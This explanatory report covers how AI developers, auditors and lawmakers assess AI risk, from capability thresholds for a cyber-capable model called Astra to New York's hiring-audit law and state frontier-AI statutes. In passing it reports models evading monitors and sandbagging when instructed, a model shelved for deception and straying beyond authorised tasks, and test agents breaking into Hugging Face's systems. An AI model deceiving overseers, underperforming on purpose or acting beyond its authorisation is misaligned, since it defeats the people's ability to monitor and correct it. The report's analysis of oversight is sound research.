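In 2026, a new OpenAI model called Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The threshold is based on a scenario in which a single attacker uses AI to break into almost any software, including military or industrial systems, or a model breaks into OpenAI's own systems.

A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected, critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

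OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and then with security experts. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the decisive evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In the experts' tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and got past the protections of both.

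The safeguards had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added software that detects misuse, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI isolated Astra's training from the internet and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

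At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had said 27 days earlier that it could not rule out the Critical level.

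Developers still have to judge how much protection is sufficient. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used known tricks for getting around safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the refusal rate the company required. Other safeguards may catch the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

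### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each risk area. Each criterion is scored at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter and 50% if it covers it decently but with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

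| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. Scores are this low partly because the criteria are demanding, adapting practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot without inventing anything. The weakest areas include some that thresholds depend on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none published the probability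 or severity of its risk scenarios, so outsiders can't tell why a threshold is set where it is.

It's hard to say how reliable the grades are. One researcher first scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed and revised the scores until few disagreements were left. Stelling and colleagues don't report how often graders agreed before those discussions, and agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that a separate team would give the same scores. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so another team could grade the same documents blind and calculate a kappa to measure agreement.

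Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21%, just above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that other assessments also count things such as safety research, whereas theirs covers only written commitments. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The criteria come from a framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and Siméon Campos is one of the graders, so companies that share SaferAI's view of good practice have an advantage.

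The grades assess only the companies' written frameworks. A company could score well with a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or with commitments it later breaks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted them. The study does not show that models from a company graded 34% cause less harm than models from a company graded 8%. Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

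### From a test score to real danger

A test can understate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to get results from the same model. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

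A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI didn't report Astra doing so on its own. Still, a low score from a model that can hide its reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from one that can't. In its August report, Anthropic lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

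Tests also become less informative near the threshold as models improve. A score of 100% on ExploitBench can't distinguish a model that has just reached the Critical level from one well beyond it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold then depends on expert judgement, which has reliability problems.

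Tests, especially written ones, can also overstate danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together represent the practical work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis done after the fact, the language-model group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

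The trial's comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which a model meets if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said in June 2025, around the time the trial began, that its models were approaching that threshold. Its biology tests include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes, but a novice whose model answers them well may still contaminate a sample or misread an instruction. A threshold based on written answers will therefore probably be met before novices can do the work. This errs on the side of caution, but it also makes the threshold a poor measure of how much danger has increased.

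However, the trial can't show that the danger is absent. About nine people finished, far too few to rule out a substantial effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding someone through practical work. Because the trial tested novices, it provides no evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, which concerns help for experts or models that do the work themselves.

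Cybersecurity tests require less extrapolation to real-world harm, because breaking into a real browser in a test is much the same act as breaking into it in a crime. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system were direct evidence of the ability that the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to generalise from a few targets to "many" critical systems. The risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how often they try, as in SaferAI's cybersecurity models.

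Models below a capability threshold can also cause harm. Earlier in 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, was not involved. OpenAI later built a simulation of the test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of trials and Astra in none. The more capable model behaved better, at least in this simulation, but a capability threshold would rank it as the riskier of the two because it measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

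### Whether thresholds bind

A threshold binds a company if crossing it forces a decision the company would not otherwise have made. Astra is the best public test so far of whether one does. Under OpenAI's framework, once a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it, the company had still not made the planned update.

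OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and stopped work on Astra wherever the new security controls were not yet in place. The Hugging Face break-in was one reason for these delays, so the threshold was not the only cause. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate controls for this work, but it wrote the standard itself, decided when it had met it, and wanted to release the model.

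In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, at some commercial cost. But these tests measured behaviour, and the reported reasons did not include crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

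OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

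Anthropic once made the firmest promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that one company can't achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels alone. It was also concerned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and adds the Risk Reports and published safety goals.

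The argument about rivals has some merit, since a lone pause might reduce the influence of the company most worried about safety. But every developer can make the same argument, and a commitment to pause was supposed to withstand competition. OpenAI's framework has a more limited exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

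Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as the latest, so the pause doesn't seem to have come with a new rule. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It is also free to resume, so outsiders could better predict its next steps from its leaders' statements than from its thresholds.

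Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and one revision changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons to follow the scenario of concern more closely. Some changes correct a badly placed threshold, while others weaken a requirement. One of Anthropic's security standards had required protection against sophisticated insiders other than those working for a state, but in May 2025 Anthropic removed that requirement. Anthropic publishes its changes, so outsiders can at least dispute them. A developer could make its thresholds more binding by letting someone else decide when it has crossed one.

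### The dispute over a common yardstick

Developers unwilling to stop alone could agree on a limit together, but they would need a shared way to measure how close each model is to it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

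Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice, often a piece of a word). The calculation uses only the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

Suppose the model gave the next three words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

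The measure has some practical advantages over a set of dangerous-capability tests. It doesn't need expert graders, it can still detect small improvements after scores on a benchmark like ExploitBench have reached 100%, and developers don't have to predict which ability will turn out to be dangerous. However, developers would have to agree on the text, keep it out of training data, and account for differences in how their models split text into tokens, which change the result.

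Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer at the perplexity limit could keep improving its models that way. The runs that OpenAI paused in August for safety reasons were reinforcement learning runs, and a perplexity limit might not have affected them. A developer could also easily game the limit by adding a final stage of training that makes a model worse at predicting the chosen text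 but no less able to do anything else.

Kaplan's objections don't rule out perplexity as one measure among several, perhaps for models that have not yet had reinforcement learning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a different political approach, with laws that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, but regulators could enforce such a limit only if they could measure the speed. Developers could test whether perplexity is good enough by comparing it, across models from several companies, with results on hands-on tasks such as the browser attack. If two models with the same perplexity differed widely in what they could break into, a limit based on perplexity would restrict the wrong models.

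## Outside audits and incident records

A developer that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and interprets the results has the same conflict of interest as a Canadian department that scores its own project. An outside audit gives part of that judgement to someone with less to gain from a favourable result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders can bring expertise that an internal team lacks, but warns that assessing AI systems effectively is still an unsolved problem, including for outsiders.

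Suppose a city hires an auditor to examine the model that ranks applicants for housing aid. The auditor first needs criteria, and can't judge whether the model is fair until someone decides which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. Access matters just as much. The auditor has to see the rankings, the applications behind them and what happened to the people near the bottom, not just a presentation from the vendor. The auditor should also be independent, and a firm that hopes the city will hire it again next year has a reason to be lenient even if it owns no shares in the vendor. Finally, the auditor must be competent in both statistics and housing policy. An audit that lacked any of these could still produce an official-looking report.

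### Certifying a process and testing a product

An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examines how the company manages its AI work. For the housing model, the auditor might ask the vendor for its risk assessment, evidence that managers reviewed it, and a record of what staff did about complaints. The auditor can check all of this without running the model. To test the product, an auditor could ask experienced caseworkers to rank a few hundred past applications without seeing the model's ranking, then compare the two rankings. The two audits could give opposite results, because a vendor can carefully document a bad model and a small firm can build a good one without keeping the paperwork.

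The certificate is some evidence that the vendor would notice and correct a fault. It gives no error rate for any product, and it doesn't show that certified companies cause less harm than others.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City requires a narrow product test. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

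For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

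### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined jobseeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

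The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Each employer makes that decision itself, and outsiders can't see how it was made.

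When researchers find no posted audit, the employer may therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, have never heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure or decided to keep it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools.

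The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ for other jobs, such as warehouse work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in it. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. One would expect this if employers mostly publish good results, but it doesn't prove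 that they do.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 in 44 reports by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because each audit contains many ratios.

Some of the audits reveal little about the tools. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real candidates for a meaningful analysis, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios don't measure the hiring tool. Three quarters of the reports used data on real candidates, but the rules allow employers with the same tool to pool their data. So an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, even if its cut-off is much stricter than the other employers'.

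Another problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. The audit would report 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2.

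Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would fall to 28%, still high enough to make the published ratios hard to rely on.

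Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. It can't exceed 1 if the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison. One auditor also stated whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed.

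### How well the city checked

New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comparison amounts to a small reliability test of the reviews, with a poor result, although nobody has ruled on whether the 17 were real violations.

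The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. So the people checking the audits also lacked some of the competence that a good audit needs.

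Mayuga also said that the department hadn't received many complaints. That is weak evidence of compliance, because 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a seller of the bias audits the law requires, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They add that the law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint, though Wright and colleagues had thought it didn't.

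The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. It may have become more active since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division, and predicts that algorithmic decision-making will be one of the department's priorities.

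### State laws on frontier AI

Three states now regulate the developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
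| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California requires the framework to include capability thresholds, measures to reduce risk and internal governance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Every three months, developers must also send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and any third-party involvement. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck (2026) finds that amendments brought New York's law closer to California's.

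Illinois has similar rules on frameworks and reports. The framework must also describe how the developer makes sure it is put into practice (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the framework requirements (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days (Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*). The developer still chooses the auditor, as employers do in New York City.

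Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is an improvement because an auditor could catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, or that releases a model before finishing the review its framework requires.

But none of the three laws appears to require a developer to prove that its assessment method works, for example by showing that two teams reach the same conclusion or that past estimates matched what happened. A developer that follows a procedure with a badly placed threshold could pass the Illinois audit, which in this respect resembles ISO certification more than a product test. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum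 of $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and $3 million for later ones.

### How to check predictions against incidents

Showing that a method works requires an outcome to compare its results with, and most AI assessments have none. Incident records could provide one. The check itself is simple:

1. Record each system's rating before anyone knows the outcome.
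2. Define what counts as an incident.
3. Record how many systems are in use and how heavily people use them.
4. Have people who haven't seen the ratings decide which events qualify.
5. Compare the incident rates of systems with different ratings.

Suppose several cities pool their records on 200 AI systems, of which assessors rated 40 high risk and 160 low risk. After a year, 12 of the high-risk systems (30%) and 16 of the low-risk ones (10%) have had a recorded incident. The high-risk systems are therefore three times as likely to have had one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 5.8. This would be decent evidence that the ratings predict harm, and better evidence than any available for the frameworks and questionnaires already in use.

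However, the figures could mislead if staff don't record every incident. The threefold difference would remain if they missed the same share in both groups, but a high rating often triggers closer monitoring, so they may miss fewer in the high-risk group. Suppose staff record incidents at 90% of the high-risk systems that have them, and at only 30% of the low-risk ones. The true numbers would then be about 13 of 40 and 53 of 160, or a third of each group, and the ratings would have predicted only how closely staff monitored the systems.

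A high-risk rating can also lead cities to prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose 40% of the high-risk systems would have had an incident, but the rating led the cities to add safeguards that prevented the incidents in three quarters of those systems. Then 10% would have an incident, the same as in the low-risk group, and an accurate rating would look like a false alarm. Analysts can partly correct for this by recording which safeguards each city added and counting near misses, such as a wrong answer that a clerk caught before a tenant saw it.

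Incident rates can't be compared if nobody knows how many systems are in use. Suppose a public database lists 300 incidents involving chatbots and 30 involving hiring tools. If a hundred times as many chatbots are in use, a hiring tool is ten times as likely as a chatbot to appear in the database. New York City has this problem with its hiring law because nobody knows how many employers use the tools it covers.

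Investigators can check whether an assessment had listed each type of failure seen in actual incidents, as Shebl and colleagues did with hospital incident reports. This is useful for finding gaps in a risk list and doesn't require a count of systems, but it can't show whether the ratings were right. A team could also do well on this check by listing every failure it can imagine.

### What incident records cover

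The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on press reports, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses software to find incidents in the news. Both over-represent events that journalists hear about and find interesting. A chatbot that insults a customer may make the news, while a family that the housing model ranked too low may never learn that a model was involved. The collections are therefore useful for finding examples for a hazard analysis, but they are poor evidence of how often incidents occur.

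It is also hard to estimate how many incidents the databases miss. The overlap method that Potts and colleagues used for hospital risks would underestimate the total, because databases that draw on the same newspapers record many of the same incidents.

The new state laws require incident reports that were previously voluntary, but only from frontier developers and only for very serious events. In California, reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's definition of a reportable incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, if this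 shows a materially greater catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Because these definitions are so narrow, a year without reports would be weak evidence that a developer's risk assessments were accurate.

The deadlines also run from different events. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and Illinois's 72 hours from when the developer learns of it. In New York, the law as signed in December 2025 counted 72 hours from when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Under that wording, a developer could have taken a month to make that determination without missing the deadline. New York and Illinois allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.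 New York lets developers amend a report, which is sensible because the cause of an incident is often unclear on the first day.

Outside researchers may not be able to use the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law (California Legislature's *SB 53*). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the number of people using the model or the developer's earlier rating of the risk. With those two additions, the state could start to compare developers' predictions with what happened.

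## Why tested components do not make a tested tool

Validating each component of an assessment tool does not validate the tool. Few designers can check a new tool against incident records yet, so they may instead cite research that validated its components. Inferring from this research that the whole tool is valid assumes that a component validated in one tool remains valid in another.

### Validity belongs to a use

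The main authorities on testing, including Samuel Messick and Michael Kane (in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*), reject the idea that tested components make a tested tool, because they tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of a result. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards* give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, the test is a good guide to readiness. But that evidence doesn't justify turning low scorers away, because they might be the children who would gain most from attending.

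Stanford HAI finds the same problem with GPQA, a respected set of science questions, because people often use its scores to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason.

Kane recommends writing out the chain of inferences that leads from the answers to the decision, then judging how plausible each one is. For a city that scores its AI systems and requires human review above a certain score, the chain might be:

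1. The answers describe the system correctly.
2. Another assessor would give the same answers.
3. Systems with higher scores are more likely to cause harm.
4. Human review reduces the harm from systems above the cut-off.

A study in which assessors agreed would support only the second inference, and even strong evidence for that inference can't make up for missing evidence on the other three.

### What changes when someone assembles the parts

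Suppose the city builds its tool from three published parts: the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository as a checklist, the AIVSS questions to score each risk from 0 to 10, and Canada's cut-offs (25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum) to convert the total into one of four levels. Each part has some support. The checklist draws on many published lists, Aviv and colleagues' raters agreed well on AIVSS severity bands, and Canadian departments have used the cut-offs for years.

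But the assessors using the parts will be city housing officials who, unlike Aviv and colleagues' raters, have had no practice and may not know what counts as a "privilege" on a computer system.

The systems are different too. The raters knew which design to assume for each threat, but the officials have to assess a ranking model from a contract and a vendor's brochure. Two officials could imagine different designs and each answer correctly for the one they imagined.

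To help the officials, the city rewrites the questions in plain language and drops a few that seem redundant. Even small changes of wording can matter, as Lorenz and Fritz found when they reworded one ambiguous question. Order can matter too, because anyone who borrows a question from the middle of a flow like the one in *VERA-MH* loses the answers meant to lead up to it.

Canada's cut-offs may be reasonable for Canada's questionnaire, but they now apply to a different total. With 24 risks each scored out of 10, the maximum is 240. A system with one critical risk (9.8) and five moderate ones (4.0 each) gets 29.8 points, or 12%, which puts it in the lowest level despite the critical risk.

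The parts can also depend on each other. A leak of tenants' records is both a privacy risk and a security risk, so the checklist could lead an assessor to score it twice. The same official also uses the checklist and does the scoring, so an official who misunderstands the model may omit one risk and underrate another.

Finally, the checklist includes unequal performance across groups, but the AIVSS questions are about flaws that an attacker could exploit. If the housing model ranks one group of applicants too low, there is no attacker and no stolen data, so the official has no sensible way to score the risk and may enter zero. Separate studies of the checklist and the scoring system would not have revealed this mismatch, because each part does what its designers intended.

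### Two calculations

The first calculation concerns reliability. Suppose the tool has three steps (choosing the relevant risks, scoring them and setting the level), and that in separate trials a second assessor reproduced each step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of reproducing all three is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Suppose a tool has three steps, and two assessors agree on 90% of systems at each step. If the steps are independent, the assessors will agree on all three for about 73% of systems. With ten such steps, the figure would be 35%. But the steps may not be independent. For three steps, the figure would be 90% if the assessors always differ on the same systems, and 70% if they never differ on the same system at more than one step. Testing each step separately can't show where in that range the tool lies.

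The second calculation concerns validity. Suppose scores on a questionnaire (A) correlate at 0.7 with an expert panel's risk ratings (B), and in another study the panel's ratings correlate at 0.7 with recorded harm (C). It is tempting to conclude that the questionnaire predicts harm. But the lowest possible correlation between A and C is the product of the two known correlations minus a term for what they leave unexplained:

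(0.7 × 0.7) − √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.49)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest possible value, which is 1. The two studies are therefore consistent with anything from no relationship to a perfect one.

The correlation could be about zero even if both studies were sound. Suppose the experts give equal weight to how sensitive a system's data is and how many people use it, and the two are unrelated. Each then correlates at about 0.71 with the experts' ratings. If the questionnaire measures only data sensitivity, and harm depends only on the number of users, its scores will be uncorrelated with harm.

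Multiplying the correlations to get 0.49 is correct only if the questionnaire score is unrelated to harm among systems with the same expert rating. The possible error is smaller when the two correlations are higher. If both were 0.9, A and C would have to correlate at 0.62 or more.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Its design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. The failure unfolded in five steps:

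1. One part of the software kept running after lift-off, although its results were meaningful only before it. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.
2. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large.
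3. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they had reasoned, wrongly, that the value would stay within limits. The error shut the unit down, as its specification required.
4. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup unit, which had failed for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle.
5. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

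The rocket failure involved several of the same problems as the city's tool. The rocket and its flight path had changed. The two units weren't independent, because they ran identical software. If each of two units has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both will fail one time in a million, but a shared design fault can raise the chance of losing both to about one in a thousand. A second assessor who uses the same flawed checklist as the first adds similarly little protection. The parts also didn't work together correctly, because one computer sent a failure report and the other treated it as measurements.

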